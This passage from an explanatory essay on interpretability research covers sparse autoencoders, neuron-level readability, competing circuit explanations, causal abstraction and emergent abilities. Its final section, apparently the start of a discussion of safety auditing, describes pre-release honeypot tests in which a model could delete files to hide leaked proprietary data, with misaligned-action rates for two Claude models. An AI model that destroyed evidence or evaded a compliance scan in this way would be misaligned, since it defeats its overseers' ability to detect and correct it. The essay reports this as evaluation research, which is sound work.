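where c is a constant list. A small network calculates the strengths from x. Training adjusts this network, the directions and the constant to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the use of features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The directions all have length 1, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making them longer and the strengths smaller.

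Suppose a layer has two activations, (3, 4), the constant is zero and λ is 0.1. A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduces the activations exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, for a loss of 0.7. If the dictionary also contains (0.6, 0.8), that feature alone reproduces them exactly with a strength of 5, for a loss of 0.5. The penalty introduces a small error, because reducing the strength to 4.95 lowers the loss to 0.4975. Some later versions avoid this error by fixing how many features may be active.

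The formula does not require that the model use the features or that people understand them. Researchers choose λ and the dictionary size, and label the features afterwards.

The reconstructions also lose information that the model needs. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Damage on this scale can raise the loss only slightly. By the loss formula for language models, if a model with 10 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens were instead trained with a tenth of the computation, by cutting weights and tokens by the same factor, its loss would be only about 8% higher.

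In March 2025, Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' messages. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that the autoencoders did worse than a linear probe, a simple baseline that learns one weight for each activation from labelled examples, and that DeepMind made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. The probe and the autoencoders used the same activations, so the information needed for detection was present, but the autoencoders had lost some of it or spread it across many features. This is good evidence against using sparse autoencoders as detectors, but weaker evidence against models having readable parts, since a better method might find them.

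### The return to neurons

Some researchers now think that the original parts were readable all along. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition. He had helped to find that evidence in 2019, when a car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He and Chris Olah took this to mean that the network was storing the feature there for later neurons to recover, but Cammarata now reports that no later neuron recovers it.

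InceptionV1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, without changing its size or training data, and now finds 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. In smaller versions, a neuron covers a broader concept, such as cars in general, instead of mixing unrelated ones. The comparison is informative because only the architecture changed, though Cammarata both retrained the network and judged which neurons were interpretable.

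For language models, the main figures come from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Each of its neurons passes one weighted sum through a smooth function that shrinks negative values, then multiplies the result by a second weighted sum. The neuron's activation can therefore be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats each sign, or pole, separately. In preliminary audits, about 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

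Many neurons that seem to respond to an arbitrary mixture of inputs developed those responses in related steps. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation. Someone who saw only the final neuron might think these inputs were unrelated.

Earlier results were much lower. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron of a small model scored 0 out of 14 because the rater could form no hypothesis about it. But the models, tools and criteria have all changed since then, so the rise from 1.7% to 90% doesn't measure how much more readable networks have become. Cammarata also warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and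 on how many weak activations one includes. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly for other voyages and for steam engines.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. For every token, the researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%, which is the increase one would expect from training with about 40% of the computation, according to the loss formula for the model with 10 billion weights. The formula's constants come from other models, so the comparison is rough, but the weak activations clearly contribute to the model's predictions.

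Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's activations by the circuits they belonged to. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that had far more effect than the others. AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the descriptions to tell texts that activate a neuron from random texts, with 95% accuracy.
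- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations from the description alone. When these replaced the deleted neuron's activations, they repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- A model wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is fairly easy. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, a judge given the description "the American West" would probably still do well at telling the neuron's texts from random ones. The texts written from the descriptions are stronger evidence, since texts written from a wrong description would be unlikely to produce such strong activations.

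Anthropic's Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons do to the output as well as what activates them. An active neuron adds the same list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the list that passes from layer to layer. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the Gospels. In both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John", because the tool is John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention "John".

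Shone and Dunlap read these contributions with the Jacobian lens and tested them by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. However, the readings depend on the quality of the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved the lens in *Circuits Updates* by discarding noisy positions from its averages.

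Most of the evidence concerns ordinary text and strong activations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the descriptions still work on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and on attempts to bypass its safeguards. This worry has a precedent in 2021, when researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT. The pattern disappeared when they used a different set of sentences.

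The point about exceptions also applies to the sparsity result. An average 2.9% rise in loss could mean that every prediction got slightly worse or that a few rare ones got much worse, and anyone looking for dangerous exceptions would need to know which.

### How many neurons a model needs at once

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights, and measured how many neurons each model needed per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning that every token passes through all the neurons. The table gives the results for the four dense families.

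| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about 20-fold. At twenty words each, descriptions of the neurons that the largest Gemma model needs on a single token would fill more than sixty novels.

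The study also found that Goodfire's model looks less sparse when the count includes an expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. Their rule then keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%, still well above 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. This has not yet been checked in Goodfire's model.

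These counts limit explanations of everything a model does on one token. They include the neurons that handle grammar, punctuation and topic, most of which have no bearing on why the model produced "Austin" rather than "Sacramento". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. In a similar task, which goes from a city to its state to the state's capital, they found that small sets of neurons represented the steps in between. A short explanation can therefore answer a question about one output, even when the model needs hundreds of thousands of neurons to produce it.

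### Overlap between layers, and pieces of the weights

A network could have readable neurons and still have superposition elsewhere. The list of numbers that passes between layers has a few thousand entries, which allows only a few thousand directions at right angles to one another. More than a million neurons may add to this list, so their contributions have to overlap. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects overlap in the shared list but not among the neurons, because compression is needed much more between layers and overlap everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, sparse autoencoders may still be useful for reading the shared list, even if they aren't needed for the neurons.

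Linsefors also cites a method that Goodfire applied to a language model in 2026. Methods of this kind split up the weights themselves, writing a layer's table of weights as a sum of simpler pieces. Each piece detects one pattern in the layer's input and adds one pattern to its output. Training makes the pieces add up to the original weights and maximizes how many researchers can delete on any given input without changing the output.

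Suppose a layer turns the inputs a and b into the outputs 2a + b and a + 2b. It can be split into two pieces that together reproduce it exactly. The first piece adds 1.5(a + b) to both outputs. The second adds 0.5(a − b) to the first output and subtracts the same amount from the second. The second piece contributes nothing when a = b, and the first contributes nothing when a = −b, but all four of the original weights affect the output in both cases.

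When the pieces add up exactly to the weights, the description has no leftover error term, unlike one built from a sparse autoencoder. Linsefors notes that Goodfire's decomposition used fewer pieces than the layers have neurons, which would be surprising if the neurons stored many more features than there are neurons. But pieces of the weights and features of the input are different kinds of things, so comparing their numbers gives only indirect evidence.

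### Several circuits for one behaviour

Sparse autoencoders, neurons and pieces of weights divide the same network in different ways, and each could give readable results. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one mechanistic explanation of a network passes the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1 or only the second is.

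The network was small enough for the researchers to try every circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. On average, each circuit had about 536 different interpretations in terms of logic gates, all consistent with its activations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to map them onto it.

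In networks trained on XOR, the median number of explanations found by the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. But XOR has only four possible inputs, which gives researchers little evidence for choosing between explanations. Training a network on up to four such functions at once reduced the number of explanations. Language models use their neurons for far more tasks, which may reduce the number further. However, the last few layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 working circuits.

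Méloux and colleagues suggest that someone who only wants to predict or control a network can accept several explanations if they state this goal, while someone who wants the one true mechanism needs stricter tests, such as requiring a justification for every part the explanation leaves out. Preferring the simplest circuit didn't settle which explanation was right in their experiments. They also recommend checking an explanation against several criteria, as Vilas and colleagues do.

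*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines the question in pretrained language models. Goodfire had asked Qwen3-32B a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer was "Scar". Deleting a group of 18 neurons changed the answer to "Simba", the character the model had to identify first. The probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24, whereas deleting 18 random neurons left it at 0.91. This shows that the group affects the answer, but not that all 18 neurons are necessary or that only this group has this effect.

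Yavuz built similar puzzles for three smaller models. For each puzzle, he chose 12 influential neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the intermediate step. He tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. On the *Lion King* puzzle, replacing four neurons was enough to change the preferred answer in one model, while the other two models needed seven and eight. On 17 of the 28 puzzles where replacing all 12 changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it. This was more common when the model was less sure of its answer.

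If changing either of two groups of neurons is enough to change an answer, naming one group as responsible is an incomplete explanation, but finding both still reveals something about the model. The groups' effects also carried over to rephrasings of the same puzzle but were much weaker on other puzzles. DeepMind had a similar problem in 2023 with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Identifying the components for one task took months, and they performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

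Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how deletion can mislead. He found 12 neurons that seemed important for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed nothing, because the neurons were almost equally active on every question. The model relied on their constant signal, and there was no sign that they carried information about the city. Comparing them with random neurons, a common check, would not have revealed this.

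Researchers studying the same behaviour in the same network can find different circuits if they make different but reasonable choices in their analysis. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that evidence from circuits doesn't hold up under such changes, and that the resulting circuits can't simply be substituted for one another. This is a practical problem for anyone who wants to submit a circuit as evidence that a system is safe.

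### Structure in untrained networks

An untrained network has random weights, so it has learned nothing for a method to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a later paper from the same group as the XOR study, warns that many methods still find something in such networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because when enough regions are tested, some will appear to respond by chance.

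The paper gives an example with an untrained version of BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive. Of 240 patterns unrelated to the reviews, about 12 will pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, and a standard statistical correction removes most of these. A simple probe could also predict the sentiment better than chance. This is harder to attribute to luck, but it isn't evidence of a mechanism, because random weights still turn different words into different activations. A probe can therefore learn to tell "wonderful" from "terrible" even when the network is untrained.

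Other researchers have found seemingly interpretable sparse autoencoder features in untrained language models. They have also matched untrained networks to algorithms that the networks can't have learned. Readable features are therefore weak evidence on their own. An intervention that produces a specific new answer, as when California features made Claude say "Sacramento", is much stronger evidence.

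The paper recommends also running every analysis on randomised copies of the network. Twenty copies are enough for a basic test, because the chance of the real network giving a stronger result than all of them by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. Researchers should also report how uncertain an explanation is and, if several fit equally well, report them all. More varied interventions can then help distinguish explanations that agree on the first few.

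### The Donkey Kong transistor

Randomised copies show when a method finds too much, but researchers need a system they already understand to check whether it finds the right thing. Jonas and Kording used the MOS 6502 chip. They ran three video games on a simulation of it and applied standard methods from neuroscience, including deleting every transistor in turn.

Deleting any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, deleting any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games, and deleting any one of the rest stopped only one or two. The transistors that only one game needed belong to general components such as adders, which happened to matter for that game and not for the others. But if only *Donkey Kong* needed a transistor, someone following the usual reasoning would call it the *Donkey Kong* transistor. The experiment correctly identified what each game depended on, but gave a misleading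 idea of what the parts do.

Jonas and Kording concluded that scientists should test their methods on systems like this chip before trusting them on brains. They also thought the deletions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, because a game uses many operations at once.

Labels for neurons can be wrong in the same way as the automated description that missed "John". Researchers who label a neuron by the texts that activate it may name the subject of those texts and miss what the neuron does. Tigges and colleagues reduce this risk by tracing which neurons activate a given neuron and which ones use its output. Shone and Dunlap reduce it by measuring what the neuron adds to the answer, and they have since used neurons to help auditors find hidden behaviours. Nobody has a circuit diagram of a large language model to check the labels against, so researchers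 would have to test these methods on networks whose workings they know, such as the hand-made curve detector.

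## When a higher-level description explains and when it only names

A label can be accurate and still explain nothing. In a play by Molière, a would-be doctor says opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to put people to sleep. "The chatbot gave in because it is sycophantic" explains just as little if "sycophantic" means only that the chatbot often gives in. The sentence could be informative if the word referred to something researchers can measure separately from the behaviour, such as a pattern of activations.

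### Four tests

Four tests help to show whether a higher-level variable, meaning a number or category that summarises many details, explains an outcome:

- Control: changing the variable changes the outcome.
- Screening off: once the variable's value is fixed, the remaining detail makes little difference to the outcome.
- Closure: the higher-level variables are enough to predict their own future values.
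- New cases: the description correctly predicts cases that nobody used in constructing it.

A barometer reading fails the control test as an explanation of storms, because pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause a storm. In Sober's example, smoking doesn't screen off the cigarettes' ingredients from cancer risk, because smokers who inhale different ingredients have different risks. The output of a network that multiplies two weights fails the closure test, because two such networks can have the same output but learn at different rates. A curve with ten adjustable constants can pass through almost any ten points, but it will usually miss an eleventh.

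The magnetisation of a mean-field magnet passes all four tests when the outcome to be explained is the swing of a compass needle. The needle responds to the average of the spins and not to their arrangement, each value of the magnetisation determines the next, and the same equation works for different magnets. Other variables pass only some of the tests, which limits what they can explain.

### Patterns that shorten a description

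The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a more lenient criterion in *Real Patterns* (1991). He held that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has found that description.

One of his examples is a set of pictures made of 900 dots. Each started as black and white stripes, and a random process then changed some of the dots. Listing all the dots takes 900 bits. If 1% of them were changed, describing the stripes and listing the nine exceptions at about ten bits each takes little more than 100 bits. If 25% were changed, even the most efficient code needs about 730 bits. At 50%, describing the stripes saves nothing, so no pattern is left.

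Dennett also discussed the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. A five-cell shape called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Someone who knows this can predict that it will be 100 cells further along after 400 steps, without working out what any single cell does. The prediction fails if the glider runs into something. Dennett thought that beliefs and desires are real in the same way as gliders, because they let us predict, with some errors, what people will do without examining their neurons. He accepted that two observers may find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and the other more accurate.

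Compression alone is not explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who define structure as compressibility, point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand. A joint record of barometer readings and storms also compresses well, because each helps to predict the other, but finding out whether one causes the other requires an intervention.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

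Causal abstraction is a formal standard based on interventions. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the two match under some mapping between their states:

τ(the network after intervention i) = the algorithm after intervention ω(i)

Here τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Intervening on the network and translating the resulting state with τ must give the same state as translating the intervention with ω and applying it to the algorithm.

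Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers from 0 to 9. They hypothesize that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. To test this, a researcher picks a group of neurons that may hold the sum of the first two, runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and saves the group's activations, which should represent 9. The researcher then runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and pastes in the saved activations. The algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12 when 9 replaces 1 + 2, so the network should also output 12.

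This is patching with a predicted result, and other results would support other hypotheses. If the neurons held only the first number, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If they held the complete sum, it would be 15. If they held the sum of the first two but no later neuron used it, the output would remain 6. The 1,000 possible inputs allow a million possible swaps, and an exact match requires the predicted output for all of them. The researcher also has to find where the network keeps the third number and test that in the same way. In practice, researchers report the percentage of swaps that give the predicted output.

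A higher-level description can fit a real network only partly. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. The swaps showed that the model still held the three numbers separately up to layer 4, and that only the complete sum was left by layer 11. In between, the hypothesis that the model had added the first two numbers matched only partially. It still did better than the same hypothesis about other pairs, probably because the model has no access to the third number when it processes the second.

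Pîslar and colleagues therefore allowed the algorithm to differ between inputs, with no intermediate step for some of them. As they tried to cover more inputs with an intermediate step, fewer swaps came out as predicted. One algorithm matched perfectly in every layer, but it adds all three numbers in a single step, so the match reveals very little about how the network adds.

### When the mapping does the computing

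The sum may be spread across several neurons. Suppose one neuron's activation is the sum of the first two numbers plus some unrelated quantity, and another's is the sum minus the same quantity. If the sum is 3 and the quantity is 1, the activations are 4 and 2. Replacing either activation alone would change both the sum and the quantity. But replacing their average with 9 while keeping the difference between them gives 10 and 8, which changes only the sum. Researchers therefore have a computer search for new coordinates in which the swaps work, usually allowing only rotations of the original ones.

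Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The proof relies on fairly weak assumptions. The number of possible inputs must be countable, and different inputs must produce different activations in every layer. It must be possible to produce any output by setting the activations of any one layer, and the network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

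Such a mapping can act roughly as a lookup table. In the addition example, (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) produce different activations, so the mapping can identify both inputs. It can then compute the algorithm's answer, 12, and produce activations that make the network output 12. The swap succeeds even if the network never adds the first two numbers, because the mapping has added them instead.

Sutter and colleagues found such mappings in practice. They used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. The algorithm chooses between the names by their order in the sentence. With a small neural network as the mapping, the algorithm matched untrained language models perfectly, although these can't do the task. With a rotation as the mapping, it came close to a perfect match with a model of 410 million weights only after the model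 had learned the task. A match under a simple mapping can therefore be evidence about the model even when a match under a complex one isn't.

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle had already raised this problem. They argued that physical objects implement all sorts of programs if we can map an object's states to a program's states however we like. Searle's example was a wall that runs a word processor. A common reply was that the causal relations must match too, as they do in causal abstraction. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) regard the new theorem as an even stronger version of the argument, because it holds even when the causal relations match.

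### Limits on the mapping

Geiger and colleagues still accept that a network implements any algorithm that matches it, because the mapping shows how to control the network. But they deny that every such match is a good explanation. People usually want to know what a system will do in cases they haven't tried, or after further training. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes are the same, whether two faces have the same expression, and whether both pairs give the same answer. If the child uses a general notion of sameness, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child relies on a lookup table for shapes and faces, there is no reason to expect this.

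Passing the new-cases test therefore depends on the mapping. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which researchers used linear mappings (weighted sums of activations) to find a model's internal variables. These variables helped predict whether the model would still succeed when the task changed slightly, for example when a question about prices used a different currency.

Allowing only linear mappings can miss information that a network stores in other ways. For example, some small networks trained to repeat sequences encode a symbol's position in the size of a pattern, not in its direction. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear mappings can also produce false matches. A parasite feature links a property that the model registers to an output that the property doesn't normally affect.

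Suppose a layer contains two numbers. The first, g, is −1 if the subject of the sentence is "man" and +1 if it is "woman". The second, n, is −1 for a singular subject and +1 for a plural one, and only n affects whether the model continues with "is" or "are". A linear mapping can describe the layer as g and n − 2g without losing information. For "The man next to the counter", g and n are both −1, so n − 2g is 1. If we replace g with 1, its value for the same sentence about a woman, and keep n − 2g at 1, then n becomes 3 and the model writes "are". Gender seems to control the verb because changing g while holding n − 2g fixed also changes n.

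The researchers found a mapping with this effect in a real language model. It is implausible that gender controls the number of a verb, but their other main example is more plausible. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might carry a one from the units to the tens. If so, with a suitable mapping, replacing its carry signal with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Such swaps worked well in the best layer. But deleting both dimensions that the mapping used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model apparently doesn't need them for addition, although other parts could have compensated for the deletion. The researchers could also use the same carry signal to change answers by amounts other than ten, which a genuine carry should not do.

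The control test result would be more convincing if it showed that the variable affects the output when the model runs normally. Sutter and colleagues compared their parasite features with a genuine feature for singular and plural. For the genuine feature, ordinary sentences already had activations in the region that produces the right verb. For the parasites, the inputs differed along one direction and the output changed along a perpendicular one.

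Other safeguards restrict the mapping before anyone sees the results. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) keeps some of the network's own activations as the higher-level variables, so there is no mapping to learn. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) assigns a separate group of parts to each variable, penalises mappings that ignore causal influences, and changes several variables at once. It acknowledges that a sufficiently complicated mapping could still pass.

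### When two interpretations are the same

A network can match several algorithms even when the mapping is simple, so researchers need to know which of them really differ. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They also devise a way to compare two models without first interpreting either.

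They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't contribute to the task, which should leave the interpretation unchanged. They then check whether a model's activations are more similar to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. If both models work the same way, the variant should be closer only about half the time. The score is 1 if the variant is closer in exactly half of the comparisons and 0 if it is always closer. In 20 comparisons, for example, a model closer to its own variant 11 times would score 0.9, and one closer to it 19 times would score 0.1.

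Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks that check whether ten numbers are the numbers 1 to 10 in some order. They wrote six programs for the task, four that sort the numbers and two that detect duplicates by counting, and made 100 networks from each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so it was hard to tell from their accuracy how they worked. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group but 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

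They also compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the task of supplying the recipient's name. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier research on their circuits. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a Pythia model with 160 million weights and apply the results to one with 2.8 billion. But they must know which parts are irrelevant to the task before making the variants. The definition also depends on the level of detail. At the coarsest level, all 600 number-checking networks nearly satisfy the interpretation "it gets the right answer".

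### Effective information

Erik Hoel proposed measuring whether a higher-level description captures more about causes than a detailed one. His measure, effective information, is the number of bits a system's present state provides about its next state when an experimenter puts the system in each possible state equally often. *Emergence as the conversion of information* expresses this as determinism minus degeneracy. Determinism is high when each state has a predictable successor, and degeneracy is high when different states lead to the same successors.

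Suppose a system has four states, A, B, C and D. If it is in A, B or C, its next state is A, B or C, each with probability 1/3. If it is in D, it stays there. *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) gives the general form of this example.

If the experimenter sets each state a quarter of the time, each is also the next state a quarter of the time. The uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, when the present state is unknown. It falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits, when the present state is known to be A, B or C, and to zero when it is known to be D. The average is ¾ × 1.585, or about 1.189 bits. The effective information is therefore 2 − 1.189, or about 0.81 bits.

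If we merge A, B and C into one state, that state and D each always lead back to themselves. If the experimenter sets each of these two states half the time, knowing the present state removes the full 1 bit of uncertainty about the next. The less detailed description has more effective information, which Hoel calls causal emergence.

But the experimenter now sets D half the time instead of a quarter. If the merged state still gets three-quarters of the trials and D one quarter, the higher-level figure is also 0.81 bits. If A, B and C each get one-sixth of the trials and D gets half, the detailed description also gives 1 bit. So the whole gain comes from changing how often the experimenter sets each state. As *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) acknowledges, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the overall gain disappears if one uses the states'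 actual frequencies.

Supporters have two replies. *Flickering Emergences* explains that setting the states equally often imitates an experiment, because the result then doesn't depend on which states happen to be common. *Causal emergence is widespread* adds that a gain appears under many other measures of causation, and that with the observed frequencies it still appears in some individual transitions, though not in the average.

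The first reply justifies using equal frequencies at one level, but it doesn't explain why they should change when we compare levels. Neural networks add another difficulty, because activations vary continuously and what counts as "equally often" depends on the scale used. Merging A, B and C still makes sense in the four-state example, because knowing which of them the system is in doesn't improve predictions of what it will do next, and the merged state is enough to predict its own future. The merge therefore passes the tests of screening off and closure, neither of which relies on the extra 0.19 bits. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) mentions later versions of the measure that also require the higher-level states to predict the detailed ones to a set accuracy.

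### Persona directions and laws of learning

A persona vector is more than a name for a trait, because steering with it changes the model's behaviour. A parasite feature might also pass this basic control test, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that steering along a direction found by a simple classifier could create the same illusion. Reassuringly, the models' scores before a reply correlated with the trait in the reply without any steering.

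The vector does less well at screening off other details. Its correlation with the trait was about 0.8, which leaves about 36% of the variation in the trait unaccounted for. A direct test would keep the score fixed, replace the rest of the activations with those from other prompts, and check whether the trait changed.

Closure would require a score early in a conversation to predict later scores without using the other activations. The forecasts of how training data would shift a model along its vectors are some evidence of this kind, though they concern training, not conversation. They are also the vectors' best result on new cases.

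Laws of learning can have the opposite strengths. The rule that sharpness settles at about 2 divided by the learning rate gives a clear way to control sharpness, since halving the learning rate should double it. The rule held in three kinds of image classifier, which suggests that it doesn't depend on most details of the network.

However, it falls short on closure, because theorists can't generally calculate how the sharpness will rise. It also falls short on new cases, because it fails when training uses small random batches. The 15 averages that stood in for all the weights of a small network pass the closure test almost perfectly, but they also do badly on new cases because they work only for three chosen inputs.

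### Emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability of language models emergent if small models lack it, large ones have it, and extrapolating from the small ones would not have predicted it. When adding three-digit numbers, for example, a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. If a model gets each digit of a four-digit answer right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁴. Accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to p = 0.32, 0.53 and 0.95. For each doubling in size, p rises by about 0.19 between the two smaller models and by about 0.11 between the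 two larger ones. It therefore shows no late jump, although the percentage of correct sums does.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. They also made image networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by scoring them in a similar way.

An important change can occur even when the score rises smoothly. Three correct digits out of four are useless to someone who needs a correct sum. Krakauer and colleagues also note that other researchers have questioned how generally the jumps disappear.

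Krakauer and colleagues think that the dispute over jumps is mostly beside the point. A program can fail until somebody writes its last loop and then suddenly work, but this doesn't make its success emergent. They list five conditions, at least some of which typically hold when something emerges:

- Adding more components produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
- The system passes through a rapid change, like a phase transition, into such an organisation.
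- The system forms compressed internal representations and uses them.
- It develops new basic elements for encoding regularities.
- Abilities that it gained on one task help with others.

For language models, they want researchers to identify internal higher-level variables that predict the behaviour so well that also knowing individual weights and activations would not improve the prediction. They argue that behaviour alone can't show that such variables exist, because training adjusts every component separately, whereas order in a gas or a magnet arises from many nearly identical parts. They also object that "scale" is a poor counterpart to temperature, because it combines the size of the network with a vast and varied body of text.

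Krakauer and colleagues' most promising example is a model trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, which developed an internal representation of the board. This might meet the condition about compressed representations, but they thought the evidence that the model used the representation to choose moves was weak, and another study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb.

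"Emergent ability", in Wei and colleagues' sense, explains very little by the four tests. It doesn't identify anything inside the model that a researcher could change, or any variable that would make other details irrelevant. It can't help with new cases either, because an ability counts as emergent only if nobody could have predicted it from smaller models. The frequencies in the modular addition network do much better on these tests. Deleting them destroys the network's ability to add, and their growing influence during training revealed progress that test scores didn't show.

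## Whether looking inside finds what testing misses

The researchers who found hidden progress in the addition network knew exactly what it was learning to do, but nobody has such a clear idea of what to look for in a chatbot. Developers mostly rely on tests to find out whether a chatbot would deceive a user or destroy evidence. Several recent studies let us judge how much evidence from inside the model adds to those tests.

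### A perfect score that needed explaining

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, that give a model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. In one, the model has been sharing a company's proprietary techniques with students, and a compliance scan is about to uncover this. During a maintenance window, the model can delete the incriminating files without leaving a record. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, took a misaligned action in about 11% of the scenarios, while Sonnet 4.5 did so in none of them.

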